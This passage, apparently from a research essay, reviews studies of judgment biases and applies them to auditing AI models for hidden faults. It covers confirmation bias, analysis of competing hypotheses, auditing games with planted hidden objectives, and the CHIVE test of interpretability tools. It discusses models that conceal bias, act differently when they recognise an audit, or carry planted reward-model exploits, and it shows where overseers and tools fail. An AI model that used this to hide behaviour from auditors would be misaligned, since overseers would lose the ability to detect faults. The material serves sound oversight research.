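Nobody can say what grade Robert should have received, so the student experiments can't show which prediction was better. *A dilution effect without dilution* (Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, 2020) used tasks with correct answers and found the usual gap in five experiments. But people were fairly accurate when they saw a diagnostic item together with an irrelevant one. They overrated the diagnostic item when it appeared alone, probably because they filled in the missing evidence in a biased way. If so, a package that shows only PRISM-4's regulation feature could make an overseer too suspicious, and the longer package would correct the mistake.

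That can't explain the beads, where the shortest sample gave the most accurate estimate. It also fits poorly with an experiment by Hotaling and colleagues, in which 19 students sorted blended faces into two families. Students were less accurate when one half of the face gave a strong clue and the other gave a weak clue for the same family than when they saw the strong half alone. The loss was larger when the two halves were shifted apart sideways. Pure averaging can't explain the results either, because students were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, and an average of two equal clues is no stronger than either. Hotaling and colleagues propose that attention moves between the top half, the bottom half and the whole face, collecting evidence until there is enough to decide. In their account, time spent on the weak half slows progress towards the right answer, and seeing the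 face as a whole helps.

The effect of irrelevant details also depends on their content. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that such details can weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how well they fit the person's idea of the category. Cookery and poetry features might make PRISM-4 seem unlike a biased model, while an equally uninformative "corporate lobbying" feature might make it seem more like one. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, found that uninformative details about a political candidate had more influence when they were of a kind that is usually informative. Political feature labels are usually informative in an audit for political bias, so removing only the obviously irrelevant labels would leave the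 uninformative political ones, which are more misleading.

People may also assume, as they do in everyday conversation, that whoever gave them a detail had a reason to. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this assumption accounts for part of the effect. If so, an irrelevant label should influence a reviewer less when they know a program listed every active feature than when a colleague seems to have picked the label out.

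### Three problems called overload

People use "overload" to mean having too many items of evidence, irrelevant items or too little time, and these have different effects. Slovic's handicappers had more items than they could combine consistently, although they had chosen each one as useful, and they became more confident. Tetlock and Boettger's students had only a few extra facts, but these were irrelevant, and the students' judgments became less confident and less extreme, so rising confidence is not a reliable sign of overload.

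Time pressure can reduce dilution. Glover (1997) found that auditors under time pressure gave less weight to irrelevant information. Other research suggests that auditors ignore irrelevant cues under moderate pressure but begin to ignore relevant ones too as the pressure increases. Pietsch and Messier (2017) conclude that time pressure can improve or worsen judgment, depending on its severity, the person, the organisation and the task.

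The remedies differ as well. A formula or checklist can combine many useful items more consistently than an unaided person, but it doesn't help if nobody knows which items are useful. Removing irrelevant items helps with dilution. Extra time helps a reviewer who is skipping relevant items, but it could also give an accountable reviewer more time to find meaning in irrelevant ones. Suppose an experiment adds forty irrelevant labels and keeps the same deadline. This changes the number of items, the proportion that are relevant and the time for each at once, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't show which remedy to use.

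### When more information helps

How an experimenter asks about confidence can change the result. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people for a range that would very probably contain the true value. The ranges were too narrow, as usual, but when people had more information, their ranges widened and their predictions became more accurate, so overconfidence fell. A reviewer might therefore become more cautious if asked to estimate lower and upper limits for the share of PRISM-4's answers on regulation that are slanted than if asked to rate confidence in a yes or no.

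*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) found that open-minded thinkers collected more information and that people who collected more performed better. The CIA chapter reports a seemingly opposite result, that medical students who aimed to collect information thoroughly made less accurate diagnoses than average. Neither result shows that the amount collected caused the difference. The two are compatible if collecting more helps when the available information is predictive and a specific question guides the search, which is how Heuer interprets the medical research.

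Heuer also expects more data to help when people agree on how to interpret it. His example is judging whether a military division is ready for combat. Analysts have established rules for what to count, so their accuracy depends mainly on whether the data are complete and correct. Forecasting a foreign country's politics has no such rules, and auditing a model's internals is currently much more like political forecasting. If researchers published how often each feature appears in biased and in sound models, audits would be closer to the military case, and additional readings would be more useful.

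Researchers still know little about how people judge evidence in real working conditions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of court decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, where judges see useful cues alongside weak or irrelevant ones, such as a defendant's demeanour. They conclude that more research is needed on how judges decide with this mix of cues, and that experiments simplify the information judges face.

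### A reviewer with hundreds of feature labels

None of these experiments used readings from inside an AI model, but some of the results probably apply to a person reading 300 labels from PRISM-4. The reviewer's confidence will be a poor guide to accuracy, particularly if the reviewer became more confident while reading. Dilution is also likely to be dangerous, because it pulls judgments towards what is normal, and if most models are sound, that makes a reviewer more likely to approve a biased one. Experience may protect reviewers less than it protects audit partners, because few people have read many such lists and learned afterwards whether they were right.

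Participants in the classic studies, however, had to use the list they were given. A reviewer can search 300 feature labels for "regulation", sort them by strength, or hide every feature that is just as active in a sound model. Hiding those features removes irrelevant items based on measured activity rather than how relevant their labels sound. Searching by keyword is riskier because it returns whatever matches the reviewer's suspicion, in sound models as well as biased ones.

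Unlike a handicapper studying a past race, a reviewer can also run a new test. Suppose the list leaves it unclear whether PRISM-4 is biased or was merely trained on a lot of policy writing. The reviewer could ask PRISM-4 and a sound model trained on similar text to assess two bills that differ only in whether they regulate AI or aviation. If only PRISM-4 is harsher on the AI bill, that comparison could be more informative than the other 299 labels, because the reviewer designed it to give different results under the two explanations.

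## Can structured methods protect judges from anchoring and confirmation bias?

A reviewer who has read the first twenty of PRISM-4's 300 feature labels has probably formed a suspicion that can affect how they read the other 280. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first estimate or hypothesis even after later evidence has undermined it. An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by the order of the evidence. It is called primacy when early items count for too much and recency when late ones do. An ideal judge has no order effects, because multiplying the odds by 8 and by ½ gives the same result in either order. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes.

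A reviewer can keep a belief despite contrary evidence without being biased. For example, a reviewer with good reasons to think PRISM-4 is sound should still think so after one mildly suspicious reading. The reviewer is biased if they rate the reading as weaker evidence because it conflicts with their belief.

Most experiments on the order of evidence have used only a few items and found recency effects. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave people 60 items and found some signs of primacy. A meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, concludes that order effects probably depend on the volume and type of information, whether people must rely on memory, and whether they are accountable. Results from short lists may therefore be a poor guide to how order affects reviewers' judgments of a long evidence package.

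### Checking an AI that is usually right

Overseers often start out believing that a model is good at its job. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how people check an AI's answers when they know it is right most of the time. The participants judged answers to factual questions, not internal evidence, so the results apply only indirectly to a reviewer of PRISM-4.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a new probability. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read two arguments by the model before the discussion, one for each answer.

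People's accuracy rose from 55% before the discussion to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but still moved towards the wrong ones. On average, the discussion multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious, reducing their average shift towards the model's answer from a factor of about 5 to about 3. It also made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant benefit. The probabilities people gave were slightly less accurate with the arguments, because the model was right three times in four and deferring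 to it usually helped. An average over all cases can therefore make a safeguard against rare errors look useless or even harmful.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model had argued for the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions probably won't work against a model that deceives competently.

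The second study gave people more time and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

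The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to guide a non-expert well. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and also scored 73%. So having both GPT-4's answer and 20 minutes of research was no better than having just one of them.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them than before, even when the answers were wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, and suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. But GPT-4 may have got some questions wrong because the available sources are misleading, in which case a fair search would also increase confidence in the wrong answer. Only ten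 people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for intelligence analysts working on particularly difficult problems. He thought that analysts usually pick the likeliest explanation by intuition, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and fail to notice that the same evidence fits other explanations too. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

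1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item. Work across each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove items that don't help to tell them apart. Keep a separate record of what you removed.
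5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you rejected.
8. Say in advance what future observations would change your mind.

Suppose PRISM-4 criticises an AI bill during an audit, and the reviewer considers three explanations. It may have a hidden bias against AI regulation. It may have a knowledge gap, and repeat common complaints about legislation because it knows little about recent bills. Or it may be reacting to the test, and be more critical than usual because it recognises an audit. Each percentage in this invented table is the probability of seeing that piece of evidence if the explanation is true. A minus marks probabilities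 below 50%.

| Evidence | Hidden bias | Gap in knowledge | Reaction to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulation features are active when the question is about the AI bill | 95% + | 95% + | 95% + |
| 2. The "criticism of government" feature is active on general questions | 80% + | 10% − | 10% − |
| 3. PRISM-4 gets facts about the AI bill wrong | 40% − | 70% + | 40% − |
| 4. It is just as harsh about an aviation bill | 40% − | 60% + | 60% + |
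| 5. It is just as harsh in chats that don't look like tests | 80% + | 80% + | 20% − |
| **Number of minuses** | **2** | **1** | **3** |
| **Probability from multiplying** | **73%** | **24%** | **3%** |

Row 1 has no diagnostic value, so the reviewer should remove it in step 4. Row 5 is strong evidence against a reaction to testing but doesn't help the reviewer choose between a bias and a gap in knowledge. Row 2 is the only strong evidence for a bias over a gap in knowledge, with a likelihood ratio of 8.

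Counting the minuses makes a gap in knowledge the most likely explanation. The reviewer gets the last line of the table by instead multiplying the percentages in each column and scaling the three results to add up to 100%. This makes a hidden bias three times as likely as a gap. The methods disagree because counting gives 40% and 10% one minus each. If the reviewer gives 10% a double minus, a bias and a gap tie at two minuses each.

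The figures in the last line assume that the rows are conditionally independent and that all three hypotheses were equally likely at the start. If the reviewer starts with a 10% probability of bias, as in the earlier example, and splits the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, the result is 37% for a bias and 55% for a gap. Counting minuses gives the same answer whatever the starting probabilities.

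Heuer calls the count only a rough ranking and suggests that analysts can put probabilities in the cells, but he doesn't explain how to combine them. His emphasis on disproof comes from science, where one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But no single reading could refute the claim that PRISM-4 is biased, because any given feature will be missing from some biased models.

The sixth step is especially useful for internal evidence because it can show the reviewer which label to check before signing the report. Suppose the label in row 2 is wrong, and the feature responds to any political commentary, which makes it equally common under all three hypotheses. Starting from equal odds again, the probability of a bias falls from 73% to 25%, and a gap becomes the most likely hypothesis at 66%.

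Heuer also distinguishes a hypothesis that lacks support from one that evidence has disproved. In 1998, US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but India could have been hiding its preparations. Similarly, if PRISM-4 has learned to conceal its bias, the reviewer should expect it to deny having one, so a denial is very weak evidence that it is unbiased.

### Early tests of ACH

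Cheikes and colleagues tested ACH on the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. Their 24 participants read about three possible causes: a crew member ramming the gunpowder in too hard, static electricity from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the causes. The researchers rated the early rounds as favouring ramming and sabotage, and the evidence as a whole as favouring friction. Half of the participants had completed an ACH tutorial and filled in a table as they read.

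After the last round, both groups still gave the most points to ramming. The ACH group gave ramming an average of 36 points and friction 32, while the other group gave ramming 43 and friction 29. ACH made no significant difference. The groups' continued preference for ramming is only weak evidence of anchoring, because participants disagreed with some of the researchers' ratings and may have had good reasons to keep favouring it.

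The evidence of confirmation bias was stronger. The more points participants gave to a cause, the more strongly they rated the next round of evidence in its favour, with a correlation of 0.31. They misread which way an item pointed in only 14 of 984 ratings, so they recognised contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. A reviewer with this bias could correctly mark an SAE label as evidence against the explanation they favour and still underestimate its importance.

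In people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. In experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons involved only five to seven people per group, and the researchers hadn't chosen participants for their experience. The result justifies testing ACH on novices, but it doesn't establish that ACH helps them.

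In 2016, another experiment tested the version of ACH that the UK's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. Participants judged a disguised version of the evidence about Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. ACH had no significant effect on how many people showed order effects or confirmation bias. However, the experiment was small and had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit (half a standard deviation).

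### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative test used a problem with a correct answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to receive half a day of ACH training before or after the task. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits he had. For example, 75% of one tribe used social media, compared with 25% of another. If the traits are treated as independent, multiplying the figures gives probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% for the four tribes.

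| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the traits were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored every trait by the same rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some totals are smaller because not everyone's notes could be scored. ACH made analysts pay more attention to diagnosticity, as intended, but analysts who used it were no better at identifying the right tribe. They were also much less likely to use the population shares, which ACH leaves out.

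Only 5 of the 25 ACH analysts followed the instruction to count just the evidence against a hypothesis. Another 19 also counted the evidence in favour, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires. Most of the untrained analysts counted both too, and only four relied entirely on evidence in favour. Dhami and colleagues therefore doubt that confirmation bias is as common among analysts as ACH assumes.

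In a questionnaire after the task, the analysts rated how useful each trait was and gave a probability for each tribe. The ACH group's ratings correlated much more strongly with the traits' actual usefulness, at an average of 0.68 compared with 0.17 for the control group. But the ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33 points. Similarly, in Pando, RelP improved the choice of relevant fields much more than it improved the predictions.

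### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe, but they added up to 177% on average in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The analysts seem to have judged each tribe separately and overestimated most of the probabilities.

Recalibration adjusts an analyst's probabilities afterward so that they add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so a program can subtract 5 points from each. Across all 50 analysts, subtracting equal amounts in this way reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total reduced it to 13. After recalibration, the small difference in accuracy between the ACH and control groups almost disappeared.

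Averaging the recalibrated answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the answers of two or three people. A company could use both methods with little effort by asking three reviewers of PRISM-4 for the probability of each explanation, scaling each reviewer's answers to add up to 100%, and averaging the results.

The size of these gains is partly due to the problem itself. Answering 25% for every tribe, without using any of the evidence, would have given an error of only 13.5 points, about the same as the average analyst's after recalibration. Averaging pulls answers towards 25%, and it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. The order of the probabilities is better evidence of a real benefit. The ranking of the tribes became more accurate as more analysts' answers were averaged, which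 didn't happen with random answers. The analysts had therefore extracted some useful information, and averaging helped to separate it from the noise.

Averaging reviewers' judgments can't remove errors they all share. If three reviewers read the same evidence package in the same order, and it opens with a misleading label, they may all make the same mistake. Giving each reviewer a different order would cancel out some of the order effects.

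### Does the layout of the table matter?

ACH uses a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) compared this layout with a table that had hypotheses as rows, and with plain text. The 161 participants, mostly students, saw 12 items already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. The researchers designed one problem so that people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and people who gave weight to contrary evidence would choose B.

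Most people chose A when they saw the standard ACH table or the text, and most chose B when the table listed the hypotheses as rows. The researchers suggest that reading across is easier and lets people consider all the evidence about one hypothesis together. This result comes from a single problem, and the layout did not affect how well people responded to the credibility of the evidence. The experiment would be easy to repeat with SAE labels, since a packager can swap a table's rows and columns without changing its contents.

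In the same work, researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, all in the standard layout. About 66% balanced evidence for and against, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, which is the ACH rule. When the researchers changed the credibility of the evidence, 98% of those who balanced both kinds changed their answer as they should have. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did so, but that group had only about nine people.

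### What defenders of ACH can reply

The UK analysts had only half a day of training, and most didn't follow the method fully, so the experiment may not show how well ACH works when analysts use it properly. The results are still relevant to an organisation that wants to adopt ACH, because its own staff would probably have similar training and take similar shortcuts. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier report that US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

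The tasks were also artificial. Real analysts rarely know all the possible explanations or have exact figures for the evidence. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should do better on a simple problem than on a messy one, so its failure on the tribes task counts against it. This argument is convincing for the steps that weigh evidence, but it doesn't cover the first step, in which analysts think of explanations, because the instructions listed all four tribes. The experiments on the USS Iowa and on Iraq used messier evidence, but they also supplied the hypotheses. If ACH helps mainly by making a reviewer consider that PRISM-4 might be reacting to a test, none of these experiments could have detected the benefit.

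Heuer argues that the table used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) records what an analyst considered, so people who disagree can find the exact cell where they differ. He doesn't promise that the method gives correct answers. The record matters to a safety board or regulator that has to rely on someone else's report. But nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, so the table doesn't always show how an analyst reached the verdict. A regulator could still use it to spot such a mismatch and ask about it, which would be harder with an essay.

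### Other remedies

Simpler methods may offer some of the same protection. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people imagined how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss contrary evidence. Before dismissing an SAE label as unreliable, a reviewer of PRISM-4 could ask whether they would have trusted the same tool if it had supported their view. The paired arguments in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues worked on a similar principle and were most useful when the model was wrong.

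Training can also reduce confirmation bias. In a 2015 experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, people played a video game that measured their bias, explained it and gave them personal feedback. After one session, they showed less bias for at least two months. Auditing games could give reviewers similar practice and feedback.

Recchia and colleagues cite several papers that found confirmation bias in language models, so using an AI overseer doesn't remove the problem. But an AI overseer could make it easier to rate the evidence separately from the verdict. A separate copy could estimate the percentages in each row of the PRISM-4 table without seeing the other rows or knowing which explanation was ahead. A program could then multiply the estimates and include the starting odds, which the UK analysts often left out. Someone would still have to check for rows that repeat the same evidence, and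 the percentages would be guesses until researchers measured them in models where the true explanation is known.

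## Does evidence from inside a model add to what the transcript shows?

Weighing internal evidence carefully can improve a verdict only if the evidence contains something the transcript doesn't. Auditing games suggest that it sometimes does. But an August 2026 test on behaviour that nobody had planted found no benefit from three tools that had all helped in earlier games.

### How the human auditors won

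The four teams in Anthropic's 2025 game began by investigating an altered Claude 3.5 Haiku however they liked. Researchers then told them about one of the model's odd behaviours and asked for its root cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. Only the three teams that could search the training data succeeded.

The winners succeeded by finding the few training documents that described the 52 fictional errors in reward models. They could then copy the list from the documents or ask the model about the subject.

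One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes using an SAE. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic then entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The search found the incriminating documents just as well without using the model's internals, although the SAE method had at first seemed to extract knowledge the model was hiding.

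The SAE had an advantage when the auditor started from an odd response instead. A search with the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But while the model was writing that recipe, the SAE showed features about reward-model errors as well as cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and confirmed that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

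Four teams are too few to show how much the SAE contributed, and Anthropic did not conclude that interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

### Auditing agents with and without training data

Later in 2025, the company built an investigator agent to play the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and read SAE features. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under conditions its developers considered realistic. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis, as a human reviewer might. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

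Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an index to the documents. In a real audit, no small set of documents may explain the fault.

In their own 2026 audit, they removed this help by training both an SAE and an NLA on general text that did not contain the planted documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the earlier game, and they varied its tools between runs. The auditor won if its report established that the audited model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models.

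Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents with the NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that called this an example of "known reward model biases" or similar. The NLA helped mainly by showing what the model's odd behaviours had in common, and did not significantly increase the number the agents found. The SAE didn't reliably help, because it had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

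The agents sometimes did worse when they had access to more training data. Those that could search only the early training text, which included the planted documents, succeeded more often than those that could also search examples from later training. The agents with access to both assumed that later training had caused the fault and spent most of their searches on the later examples.

Some of the researchers' choices may have favoured the NLA. They changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier scheme had undervalued it. They also read activations from a layer where previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

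The NLA also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the planted documents. A description that mentions the documents could come partly from that knowledge and not just from the activation. This matters much more to an auditor who wants to know why the model wrote a particular sentence than to one who wants to know what is wrong with the model.

### CHIVE: testing explanations by editing the prompt

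Karvonen and colleagues study behaviour that nobody planted, and judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the model does when the prompt changes. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses AI agents to find unexpected behaviours and run the experiments that change the prompt.

For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain animation code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said the range was 2 to 9.

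CHIVE collected 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes-or-no question that could identify it in a single response. Another model then answered that question for all 30 responses. In the randomNum case, it found the error in 26 of the 30.

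Opus then looked for the cause by making edits to the prompt, usually 10 to 15, and collecting 30 new responses after each one. When it renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. When it removed all the code around the function, the error remained in about 93% of responses. The parameter names therefore caused the error, not the surrounding code. A separate judge scored how well the experiments supported each explanation, and the researchers kept only the investigations with high scores.

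Each investigation produced up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. The false claims were plausible, because Opus had considered each edit worth testing. After filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't repeat, they had 682 true and 612 false claims about Gemma.

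A second AI model, the predictor, read the transcript and one claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it had only these two texts. In the other conditions, it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times, choosing which part of the transcript to examine each time. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

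### No tool beat the transcript

The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the scores for the claims about Gemma:

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
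| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Like d′, AUROC doesn't depend on how readily a predictor calls a claim true. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, the two are related by

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the inverse of z. Opus's d′ again barely changed with the NLA, but Gemini's fell from about 1.16 to 0.56. An ideal judge would have lost nothing, so the loss must have come from how Gemini used the descriptions.

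Changing the amount of evidence did not help either. Opus did no better with two or ten calls instead of five, or with half or twice as many tokens per call. It also did no better on short transcripts when it received the NLA descriptions of every token at once. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool and found no improvement. The result also held for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering.

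Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without running it. Opus probably scored below that maximum, though. On unfiltered claims about Qwen3.5-397B, a copy of that model trained on other CHIVE results scored 0.033 higher than Opus did from the transcript. The copy's extra accuracy probably didn't come from special access to its own internals. When Karvonen and colleagues trained two smaller models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

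### The missing causal link

The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI judge read the NLA descriptions the predictor had chosen for 479 true claims, and it found an explicit causal statement for only three (0.6%). Reading the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%. The predictor had to infer the cause from hints, such as a concept appearing near the behaviour, often across thousands of tokens of tool output.

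The hints had some diagnostic value. A second judge, which didn't know which claims were true, found at least one supporting hint for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Finding a supporting hint therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 50% probability that a claim was true to 61%. But the hints mostly repeated what the predictor could learn from the transcript. The hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript alone on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

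The tools did influence the predictor's answers. The NLA made Opus more reluctant to predict a change, and it reversed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Some of these reversals corrected the verdict. In an earlier run, Gemma had misread an odd piece of code, "*&a5", as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the program. A decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, had left it behind. The predictor first gave a 25% chance that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the code without the surrounding decompiler output. The NLA's output mentioned compiler optimisation at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers. This raised the predictor's estimate to 72%, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

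In other cases, the NLA's omissions misled the predictor. Gemma had turned the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" into a story about an actor's secret charity work. When "Crew" was replaced with "Fans", the story no longer involved charity. But the NLA's description of "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 34% to 20% that the change would matter.

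The lack of an explicit causal statement should have almost no effect on a judgment. Even if such statements appeared for 1.2% of true claims and never for false ones, their absence would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 0.988. An evidence package could print this figure next to the NLA's output, so that an overseer doesn't treat a missing statement as evidence that a suspected cause is irrelevant.

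Activations may not contain the causal link, in which case an overseer would need tools that trace the computation between layers. Or the link may be there and current tools may fail to report it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. An AI judge then read an NLA description and decided whether the mark had influenced Qwen.

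Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by letting it read several layers and earlier tokens, and by rewarding it for true statements. It did better on most of their tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. It is also possible that training doesn't reward an NLA for reporting such information.

CHIVE did not test gradient attribution or RelP. Both methods beat the baseline throughout Pando. They measure influence on the output, which is closer to what CHIVE studies.

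### Why the tools helped in the games

Karvonen and colleagues argue that training a model on a narrow fault leaves unusual, easily noticed content in its activations. In the game of Taboo, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Similarly, the concept of reward-model errors stands out when it is active while the model writes an omelette recipe. By contrast, when Gemma misdescribed randomNum, the cause was visible in the prompt.

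Most of the tools failed on Pando's planted rules, so planting a fault isn't enough to make them useful. Their usefulness seems to depend on whether the internals contain something relevant that the transcript lacks. Denamganaï (2026) makes this a general principle in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, where an overseer who reads a model's internals can outperform one who reads the transcript alone, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. For example, when PRISM-4 criticises an AI bill, the transcript already shows the subject, so regulation features can't show whether a hidden bias or the bill's contents caused the criticism.

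### Finding an explanation and checking one

The auditing agents had to find an explanation, while the CHIVE predictors had to check one. CHIVE's scores therefore don't measure how well NLAs suggest hypotheses for other methods to test, which defenders of NLAs often say is the tool's best use.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on the four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause for something Opus 4.6 did. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. Each model tried ten times per case. In every case, both models named the NLA's suggested cause among their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the case in which Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, Opus 4.1's first guess was the faulty training data in nine of ten attempts.

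This suggests that the NLA was less essential in those cases than it appeared. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, and their choice of details may have made the causes easier to guess. Guessing from behaviour was much less effective in the auditing game, where agents with neither the NLA nor the training data almost always failed. The NLA led agents to an unlikely explanation that they rarely thought of on their own.

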